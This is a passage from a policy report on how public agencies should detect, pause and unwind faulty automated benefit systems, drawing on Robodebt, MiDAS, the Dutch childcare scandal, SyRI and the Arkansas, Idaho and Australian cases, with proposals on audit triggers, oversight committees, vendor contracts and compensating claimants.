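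The agency kept issuing automated findings for 15 months after the April ruling. One of the claimants affected was Grant Bauserman, whose case the Michigan Supreme Court described in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). In December 2014 the agency told him that he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He protested in time through the agency's website, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, it declared its finding "null and void".

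A state audit found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The overturn rate was close to the real error rate, but appeals had settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, so a count of successful appeals would have missed most of the wrongful findings. Many people never had a fair chance to appeal. Teddy Broe, another claimant in the Supreme Court case, missed the notices because the agency had sent them to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended.

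The appeals backlog was a weaker signal because it had begun to grow in June 2013, before MiDAS launched, so an official could reasonably have blamed something other than MiDAS. The backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, as FOX 17 (2016) reported from the audit.

It isn't clear what made the agency act. By August 2015, judges had been criticising the system for more than a year and the appeals backlog had just peaked. Local television was also reporting on false accusations around this time. Bauserman's class action can't have been the cause, because his lawyers filed it a month after the change. The agency kept using MiDAS but required trained staff to review every potential fraud case.

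### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced a model to identify childcare benefit claims that might be incorrect or fraudulent. Unlike Robodebt, and apparently MiDAS, it used machine learning, adjusting itself as it gained experience. According to Amnesty International's summary of its report *Xenophobic Machines*, the authority used nationality as a risk factor, so people without Dutch nationality received higher scores. The self-learning then reinforced this pattern, much like the feedback loops that can arise when a model is trained on its own flags.

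A civil servant had to review each person the model flagged, but received no information about why the score was high. The authority suspended parents' benefits and demanded repayment. It falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly from low-income families, of fraud. Some lost their homes. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Even the account by Amnesty, a campaigning organisation that puts heavy stress on the algorithm, suggests that the model was only part of the problem. The authority also applied harsh rules, interpreted the law rigidly and recovered money ruthlessly. If it had only removed nationality from the model, different parents would have faced the same treatment. A trigger that only switched off the model would have left caseworkers to choose the next families by hand.

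Two simple checks would still have helped. Before launch, someone outside the fraud team could have read the list of risk factors and asked for a legal justification of each, without needing any data. An audit sample could have shown how often the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch parents compared with Dutch parents.

Amnesty reports that the authority needed to show that the system was efficient, and so had reason to recover as much money as possible whether or not the accusations were true. When success is measured by money recovered, a wrongful demand counts as a success if the parent pays. Robodebt's planners also judged their scheme by expected savings, as Britain's tax authority did with its child benefit pilot.

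### The delays, and what a trigger would have changed

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Fixed rule | Apparently fixed rules | Self-learning model |
| Start | 2015 | October 2013 | 2013 |
| First known warning | November 2014, legal advice | 29 April 2014, a judge's ruling | Amnesty's summary gives no date |
| Stop | November 2019 | 7 August 2015, when staff review became compulsory | Amnesty's summary gives no date |
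| Delay | 5 years | 15 months | Can't be calculated from these dates |
| What ended it | Legal advice and litigation | No official explanation; appeals and press criticism came first | Political scandal; the direct cause is unclear |

Different triggers would have acted at different times. The three below are illustrative.

| Trigger | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| No launch until the agency has answered any legal advice against the method | Before launch | Probably no effect |
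| Pause if more than 10 of 100 audited decisions are wrong | Probably in the 2015 pilot or soon after | Within the first month or two |
| Pause if a judge or tribunal faults the method and the agency hasn't appealed or fixed it within 60 days | Two months after the first such ruling | End of June 2014 |

The audit would have been the quickest way to catch MiDAS. With 85% of findings wrong, a sample of 20 cases would have contained about 17 errors, well above any plausible limit. The third trigger would have been slower but still valuable. The agency made about 34,000 wrong findings by computer in just over 22 months, or some 1,500 a month. If it made them at an even pace, stopping at the end of June 2014 would have spared people about 20,000 false accusations.

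The result of a Robodebt audit would have depended on how the department defined an error. A debt stood unless the person produced evidence against it. If auditors had counted a debt as wrong only when someone disproved it, the measured error rate could have been low because people hadn't kept old payslips. Britain's child benefit figures may have the same problem. When someone doesn't respond, an audit should record the result as unknown and then try to get the evidence from an employer or a bank.

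Officials who hide things could defeat any of these triggers. Staff who kept any mention of averaging out of a Cabinet paper could also have kept a bad audit from their minister. Hiding the audit would have been harder if auditors from outside the department had drawn the sample and published the count every month. The Ombudsman had to rely on the departments' account of their legal advice, but checking 100 debts against payslips would have given an answer that didn't depend on the departments' honesty.

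The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and several would help warnings to reach people who can act on them:

- Any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a change in the law should go to ministers with the proposal.
- Within three months of receiving draft legal advice, Social Services should have it finalised or record why not.
- The departments should identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials.
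- Front-line staff should have better ways to report problems, and managers should have to respond.
- The government should consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

These recommendations would probably have exposed Robodebt's legal problem much earlier. But none of them sets an error rate at which an agency must stop, so a lawful system with a high error rate could still continue for years.

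### Why the warnings look clearer now

The important warnings are easier to pick out for someone who knows how these cases ended than they were for officials at the time, who saw them among many other documents. The consultants who noted Michigan's missing records mostly praised MiDAS for making the agency more efficient, and problems with transferred data are common when an organisation replaces an old computer system. In Australia, an official who joined in May 2017 and knew nothing of the deception would have found a recent Ombudsman's report declaring the scheme lawful.

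A rule that stopped a system at every warning would also do harm. Suppose an agency receives 40 warnings a year about its software, and two of them concern serious faults. Stopping every time would interrupt service 38 times when there was no serious fault, but ignoring the warnings would leave the two serious faults in place. Auditing 100 decisions after each warning would mean reviewing 4,000 files a year. At half an hour per file, that is 2,000 hours, or a little more than one full-time job. The agency should therefore respond to most warnings with a quick audit that has a deadline, and use the result to decide whether to pause the system.

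Hindsight can also make a delay look shorter than it was, because there may have been warnings before the first known one. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known Robodebt was unlawful, and preferred to assume a blunder. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In 2026 another judge of the same court wrote that if the lack of a legal basis wasn't clear in March 2015, it certainly was by 2017. Michigan has had no comparable inquiry into what officials knew, so someone at the agency may have noticed the missing records before April 2014.

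### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Three notorious cases can't show how agencies usually come to stop a system. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused, cancelled or banned. They looked for every example they could find by asking experts in each place and searching news reports, government documents and websites, mostly in 2020.

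| Stage when it ended | Systems |
|---|---|
| In development | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After implementation | 31 |
| Banned or suspended in advance | 18 |

Excluding the advance bans, 31 of the 43 systems (72%) ended only after agencies had put them into use. Amsterdam, which stopped after a pilot, would have been in a small minority.

The researchers also recorded what influenced each decision. Most systems had more than one factor, so these figures add up to more than 61.

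| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

An agency can measure effectiveness, the most common factor, against a limit set before launch. A stopping criterion could therefore have covered at least part of what led to the decision in about half of the cases. The counts don't cover how many agencies had such a criterion, or whether the doubts about effectiveness came from the agency's own data or from newspaper reports. Among the 31 systems that ended after implementation, 17 had faced critical media coverage, and 18 ended as a result of a government review or legal challenge.

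The overall percentages are a poor guide to benefit systems. More than half of the sample, 32 systems, came from policing and the courts, and many of those were for facial recognition. Only 12 concerned welfare and benefits, including Robodebt and MiDAS. A city council that bans facial recognition before the police have bought it is making a different kind of decision from an agency that must keep paying claimants while it switches software off.

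### Forty campaigns to end an algorithm

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) presents timelines of 40 campaigns against algorithms used in fields such as benefits, policing, hiring and social media. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, and the other 16 were still in use.

The researchers divide the process into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Typically, someone notices a harm, and critics gather evidence about its cause and publicise their findings. They then press the system's owner, who decides whether to keep it, and sometimes its use ends. Campaigns can repeat a phase, for example when an owner dismisses the first evidence and critics have to collect more.

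In Arkansas, a new algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received under Medicaid. One of them asked the state to turn it off and go back to assessments by people. State officials could not explain why that person's hours had fallen. They resisted the request, and the state gave up the algorithm three years later, after a court invalidated it. Jordan was still using an algorithm called Takaful to allocate cash payments in 2024, despite a campaign against it.

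In cases like these, people outside the agency do the early investigating, and they are slow because they lack the data. Claimants showed Michigan's judges in the spring of 2014 that the fraud findings were false. Journalists explained the missing records only in 2017, after they used a freedom of information law to obtain consultants' reports that the agency already had in 2014. A monthly audit lets an agency find a fault and investigate its cause without waiting for a campaign, and a written limit commits the agency to a decision.

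Johnson and colleagues chose cases that covered different fields and had enough public documentation to reconstruct events, and they stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new themes. This is a sound way to learn how campaigns unfold, but the sample isn't representative, so the 24 abandoned systems out of 40 don't mean that campaigns succeed 60% of the time. Johnson and colleagues also suspect that some owners had unpublished reasons for stopping, such as financial forecasts.

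### The systems nobody counted

Both studies depend on public records, which are more likely to cover systems whose ending was publicised. Suppose agencies stop 200 systems, 100 quietly because they missed an internal target and 100 after a press investigation. If researchers find five of the quiet cases and 50 of the publicised ones, the press will appear to have influenced 91% of the decisions, although the true figure is 50%. Written criteria may therefore work more often than these studies suggest, because journalists have little to investigate when an agency stops a system early.

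The samples also leave out systems that worked well, so they can't be used to work out what share of systems fail or how often a given trigger would have halted a good one. Systems that failed without anyone noticing are missing too, which makes it impossible to know how many faults escape both the agency and its critics. MiDAS's failure might have gone unnoticed for longer if fewer people had brought their old paperwork to a hearing.

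Both studies are too old to include the systems that US agencies retired around the federal deadline of April 2026. If those agencies' public inventories recorded each system's pass mark, its last audited error rate and why it was stopped, researchers could compare systems that agencies stopped under their own criteria with those that outsiders forced them to stop.

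## Who can order a stop, and what happens to claimants

In both Robodebt and MiDAS, warnings reached people who couldn't switch the system off, or who could but didn't. A trigger therefore has to name someone with the power to stop the system. The agency also needs to know where cases will go once the software is off, and what it owes the people the software has already harmed.

### Where to put the power

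| Who orders the stop | Independence | Speed | Access to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Low, because the manager answers for the programme's results | Hours | Full |
| Chief AI officer or agency head | Moderate | Days to months | Through staff |
| Outside regulator | High | Months | Whatever the agency discloses or the regulator can demand |
| Court | Highest | Days for a few plaintiffs, often years for everyone | Whatever the parties put in evidence |
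| Legislature | Independent of the agency, but political | Usually months or years | Reports and hearings |

A recent Australian case shows how slowly a senior official can act even with the power and the evidence. People on unemployment benefits there must attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, people who repeatedly failed to do so received penalties, and the third penalty cancelled their payment for at least four weeks. In April 2022, Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials had to consider whether cancelling was appropriate. But nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that someone had no reasonable excuse. The software followed a fixed rule and didn't learn from past cases.

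The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the delay in pausing unlawful benefit cancellations. Outside lawyers raised the problem with the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations in September 2023. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024. Its head, the Secretary, paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning. There were 985 unlawful cancellations over about 27 months. If they were evenly spread, about 350 came after the warning.

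Internal checks had missed the fault because staff were comparing decisions with the existing process, which both agencies believed was lawful. The Ombudsman couldn't step in earlier because the department didn't tell his office until late November 2024. Even then, he could only recommend changes.

US federal agencies have a Chief AI Officer and an AI Governance Board of senior officials, according to Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025). Both are more independent than a programme manager, but neither is likely to see a benefit system's results every week. A legislature can end any system, but only if a majority agrees, as opponents of Medicare's WISeR pilot have found.

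An agency can get both speed and independence by separating the power to pause a system from the power to restart it. The programme manager should be required to pause the system when it crosses a limit, and should be able to pause it sooner without approval. If the manager hasn't acted by the end of the next working day, the duty should pass to the agency head. Only someone outside the programme should be able to approve a restart, because restarting a faulty system harms claimants again.

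### A standing monitoring committee

Large clinical trials often have a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians who don't run the trial and have no stake in its result. The committee sees how patients are doing on each treatment, which the researchers usually don't. After each review, it advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. A benefits agency could set up a similar committee with a statistician, a benefits lawyer, an experienced caseworker and someone who represents claimants.

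Such a committee would have both independence and regular access to data, which nobody in the table has. It could also weigh signals that no single limit covers. A slightly higher denial rate, two odd tribunal rulings and a dozen complaints about an upload page may each look minor, but together they could justify a pause.

A committee that meets quarterly could miss three months of harm, and it would depend on the agency for information. One that looked only at error rates would probably have missed the fault in Australia's system, because the computer was doing what everyone expected. Keeping interim results confidential is also harder to defend than in medicine. There, it stops the results from influencing doctors and patients, but in a benefits agency it could keep claimants from learning about a fault that affects them. The agency could also ignore the committee's advice while citing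 the committee as a safeguard.

Most of these problems are fixable. Auditors can send results, legal warnings and complaints straight to the committee, and automatic triggers can cover the weeks between meetings. The agency can publish the committee's advice, and the agency's head can give written reasons for rejecting it. If a quarterly committee had learned of the Australian lawyers' warning in September 2023 and secured a pause by the end of December, it would have prevented about 220 cancellations. A small agency with one eligibility calculator doesn't need its own committee, but several agencies could share a committee.

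### Arkansas: a stop over public notice

Courts are the most independent of these bodies, but they rule on the legal claims people bring, which may have little to do with how often a system is wrong.

Arkansas's Medicaid programme covers home care for people who would otherwise qualify for a nursing home. Until 2016, nurses used their judgment to set the hours. The state then introduced a formula that put people into groups based on their diagnoses and assessment answers, and each group had a limit on the hours a person could receive. Seven people who later sued alleged that their hours had fallen by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

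The first ruling on the formula came in a federal case, *Jacobs v. Gillespie*. After a trial in October 2016, the judge found that the claimant had received inadequate notice but rejected her argument that the state had no ascertainable standards for setting hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) presented the ruling as relief for more than 7,000 people. But because the claimant won only on notice, the state could keep the formula if it explained the changes properly.

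The seven plaintiffs sued in state court on 26 January 2017. Just 12 days later, the judge barred the state from reducing their hours under the formula, but the order protected nobody else. On 14 May 2018, more than 28 months after the launch, he barred the state from using the formula for anyone. He found that the public notice of the new rule hadn't described the nature and significance of the change. His ruling didn't depend on whether the formula gave people enough care. The dates of both orders come from the Arkansas Department of Human Services.

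An agency can fix that kind of fault without changing the software. Within days, a legislative committee approved an emergency rule that let Arkansas use the formula again. The judge suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. In April 2019, the state's Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding because the department had properly adopted the emergency rule, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

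### Idaho: a stop over due process

Idaho used a "budget tool" to calculate how much Medicaid would spend each year on care for adults with developmental disabilities. From July 2011 the state sent people notices of lower budgets, and those who sued argued that the notices didn't explain the cuts, according to Midpage's *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2014). The court first blocked reductions for the named plaintiffs, then extended the order to everyone in the programme in 2014. The ACLU of Idaho, which represented the plaintiffs, said the injunction would restore more than $16 million in assistance.

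On appeal, the state argued that calculating a lower budget didn't give anyone a right to a hearing. Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) reports that the appeals court upheld the wider injunction. A smaller budget means less care for the claimant, but other agencies may be tempted to make the state's argument because software often produces a score or a budget and a person then makes the formal decision.

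In March 2016, nearly five years after the first notices, the court ruled against the formula itself. It held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights and hence violates due process", as quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. Due process is the constitutional requirement that government act fairly before taking something away.

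Under the settlement approved in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, existing budgets stayed in place while the state designed a new tool, which the court thought might take two years. In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work, but according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, Idaho has yet to introduce a fair system. Freezing budgets protects people from cuts, but someone whose condition worsens also needs a way to request a larger budget.

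### SyRI: a stop on human rights grounds

Dutch public bodies used a system called SyRI to combine data on people's work, benefits and taxes and flag those at high risk of fraud. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, they used it only in neighbourhoods with many low-income households. In February 2020, The Hague District Court held that SyRI violated the right to private and family life and struck down the 2014 legislation behind it, so the stop took about six years.

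The SyRI judgment went further than the one in Arkansas, because the government couldn't fix the problem with a better notice. But it applied only to SyRI, not to the separate model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The government later proposed a law to allow algorithmic analysis of even more data.

| | Arkansas | Idaho | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for the general stop | Inadequate public notice of the new rule | Due process | Right to private and family life |
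| Time until the stop covered everyone | 28 months | About 3 years for the cuts, nearly 5 for the formula | About 6 years |
| Effect of the stop on claimants | Delays to applications and yearly reviews | Existing budgets continued | No payments depended on the system |
| Question to settle before launch | Has the agency told the public what will change? | Can it explain each cut to the person affected? | Does the purpose justify collecting this much data? |

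An agency's lawyers could answer the questions in the last row before the software makes its first decision. A monthly audit of errors might miss all of them.

### What the contract must allow

An agency that buys its software also needs the vendor's cooperation to stop it. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets out the rules for US federal agencies. The memorandum, M-25-22, covers contracts from solicitations issued since about the start of October 2025, and older contracts that agencies renew or extend after that. It doesn't bind state agencies like those in Arkansas and Idaho.

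| What the agency needs | What M-25-22 provides |
|---|---|
| Test data the vendor can't see | Agencies must use data they have defined for independent evaluations, and the vendor should not have access to it |
| Access and time for testing | Vendors must provide both, or may run the tests themselves if the agency monitors them closely |
| A record of each decision | No specific requirement for logs |
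| Suspension without penalty | No provision |
| Return to an earlier version | Encouraged if a new version fails its performance standards |
| Handover to another system | Contracts must include protections against dependence on one vendor, such as knowledge transfer and portable data and models |
| Criteria for ending use | Agencies should set them "where practicable" |

M-25-22 lists the criteria for ending use among the tasks for managing a contract after it is signed, when the agency has lost most of its bargaining power. If the criteria require weekly error counts or a shutdown within a day, the contract has to include those terms from the start. M-25-22 also prohibits contract terms that bar agencies from sharing test results internally, but a vendor could still try to prevent publication.

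Pricing can also discourage a pause. Suppose an agency pays $3 per claim and guarantees the vendor at least 10,000 claims a month. A four-month pause would cost $120,000 for software that nobody was using, on top of the caseworkers who replaced it. M-25-22 lists the absence of minimum spending requirements among the practices that agencies can favour when they compare bids. But a vendor that earns nothing during a pause may move its engineers to other work, so the agency should agree a separate rate for help in finding the fault. An illustrative clause could cover both points:

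> The agency may suspend the software at any time by written notice, and the vendor must take it out of use within one working day. The agency will pay no usage fees during a suspension and owe no compensation for it. The vendor must keep all decision records available, restore the last approved version on request, and provide two engineers, at the hourly rate in this contract, to investigate the fault.

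### Making sure the system has stopped

Australia's pause didn't stop every cancellation. After 4 July 2024, another 45 people lost their payments automatically under a separate provision, which the department didn't pause until 24 September. In late 2025 staff were still holding back the paused cancellations manually, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The day after a stop, an agency should check a sample of cases, including cases that could reach the same result through a different process.

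The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations says it resumed two parts of the Targeted Compliance Framework on 26 October 2026 and expects to resume the rest in early 2027. In August, its Secretary, Duggan, made resumption conditional on tests, better guidance for staff and his own satisfaction that the system would operate lawfully (*Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). His statement didn't include an error rate or sample size that would count as a pass. ACOSS, an Australian welfare organisation, had called the whole framework "fundamentally flawed" after the consultancy Deloitte could give no assurance that the framework's software worked lawfully.

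### Paying people during the review

Payments continued during Australia's pause because the paused part of the software only took payments away. When software also grants benefits, the agency has to decide what people receive during a pause. Existing claimants can keep receiving the last undisputed amount. New applicants have no such amount, so the agency could pay them provisionally based on the income they declare and check it later.

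If an agency keeps paying claimants during a review, some of them will turn out to be ineligible. Suppose it pays 1,000 people $400 a month for three months and then finds that 100 of them didn't qualify. The mistaken payments come to $120,000. If the agency had withheld payment from everyone, the other 900 would have gone without $1.08 million they were owed. The agency should also promise not to reclaim the mistaken payments except in cases of fraud. Otherwise, each of the 100 would owe $1,200 after the review.

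### Reopening past decisions

The agency should reopen decisions from the date the fault began, including those that nobody appealed. The Australian department went back to April 2022 and reviewed the cases of all 964 people whose payments it had unlawfully cancelled. But it recommended compensation only for those who would have kept their payments if an official had used the new discretion properly, a total of 651 people by 1 December 2025.

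The department reasoned that its compensation scheme requires proof of actual loss in each case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the cancellations were unlawful whatever an official might have decided, and found the approach neither fair nor reasonable. The department was also trying to work out, up to three years later, what an official would have decided, because none had made a judgment at the time. The Ombudsman found that the background information in some files was minimal and generic.

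Paying everyone would have been simpler. Four weeks of the main unemployment payment came to at least A$1,430 in 2025, so paying the other 313 people would have cost roughly A$450,000. That is about 1% of the A$44 million the government announced in December 2025 to fix the framework (The Point, 2026). Some of the money would have gone to people who could lawfully have lost their payments, but a case-by-case review also costs money and makes everyone wait.

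This argument is weaker for a larger group. In discussing concerns about the separate provision, the Ombudsman cites a Guardian report of an analysis that found more than 300,000 unlawful cancellations. For a group that size, an agency could audit a random sample of each type of decision, reverse all decisions of a type if most of those sampled were wrong, and review the rest individually.

### Telling people and repaying them

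The department announced the Australian pause in February 2025, almost eight months after it began, although a note in its published statistics had mentioned it in November. In June, it began writing to the people it had harmed. A letter dated 7 February 2025 still warned a job seeker that another failure could lead to cancellation, which couldn't happen during the pause. A shutdown plan needs to cover standard letters, because software often sends them automatically.

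In its first letters about the review, the department didn't tell people when or why it had cancelled their payment. In later letters, it told people they would receive compensation but gave the amount separately. A useful letter would explain when and why the agency made the original decision, what went wrong, how much it will pay, how it worked out that sum and how to ask for more.

By December 2025 the department had repaid 604 people a total of about A$873,000, an average of A$1,445 each. That is close to four weeks of benefit at 2025 rates, so the repayments probably included little for other losses. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a second claim.

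Interest can cover part of that loss. If someone went without A$1,430 for three years, simple interest at 5% would add about A$215. But borrowing the same sum on a credit card at 20% would have cost them about A$858 in interest. An agency could pay the missed benefit and standard interest automatically, then invite claims for any further loss.

Making people claim is likely to leave out those who most need the money. First Nations people made up 46% of those with unlawful cancellations, compared with 16% of people using the employment service, and 24% of the whole group had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness. Of the 313 people the department didn't recommend for compensation, only 54 sent more information. Since October 2026, the department has used its own data to identify people who are likely to qualify and invited them to claim, which is an improvement, but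 they still have to apply.

An agency also needs records to reopen decisions. For each decision, it should keep the facts the software used, the version that was running, its output, and any staff notes. M-25-22 tells agencies to let vendors keep government data only when the contract reasonably requires it. This limit protects privacy, but the agency must copy the records before the vendor deletes them and keep the copies until the deadlines for appeals and compensation claims have passed.

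### What a stop costs

Four weeks after the Arkansas court barred the formula, the state had 870 unprocessed applications, and 1,360 of the about 8,800 people in the programme were overdue for a yearly assessment. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the state believed it had no lawful way to decide these cases. Legal Aid wanted nurses to set the hours again, but a federal Medicaid official wrote that his agency hadn't approved any alternative and wouldn't approve one that relied on professional discretion. Legal Aid's lawyer replied that federal rules didn't require an algorithm and that nurses had used discretion before 2016.

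Whoever was right, the state should have settled the question before launching the formula. The federal government paid about 70% of the programme's costs and could have withheld money if the state broke the programme's terms. An agency should therefore get the programme's funder to approve its fallback process and the software together.

Staffing is the other constraint on stopping a system. Suppose software that handles 10,000 cases a month is stopped, and the agency has 40 caseworkers who can each decide eight cases a day. Over 20 working days they would decide 6,400, so the backlog would grow by 3,600 a month and reach 10,800 after three months. If 3,000 of the monthly cases are routine renewals, the agency could extend those awards for six months, which would cut the three-month backlog to 1,800. It would have to stagger the extensions so that 9,000 renewals didn't all come due in one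 quarter. Staff could then put people with no income first.

Approving requests by default, as Medicare's contractor in Ohio planned to do, can also prevent a backlog where a wrong approval does little damage.

A rehearsal would show whether these numbers are realistic. Once a quarter, one office could work for a day without the software, using the written fallback rules and real cases. If its caseworkers each decided five cases instead of eight, the agency would know that its 40 staff could decide only 4,000 cases a month. It could then train people from other teams or arrange temporary help before a real pause. The rehearsal would also test whether staff can open the files they need without the vendor's software, and whether the system stops sending letters when someone switches it off.
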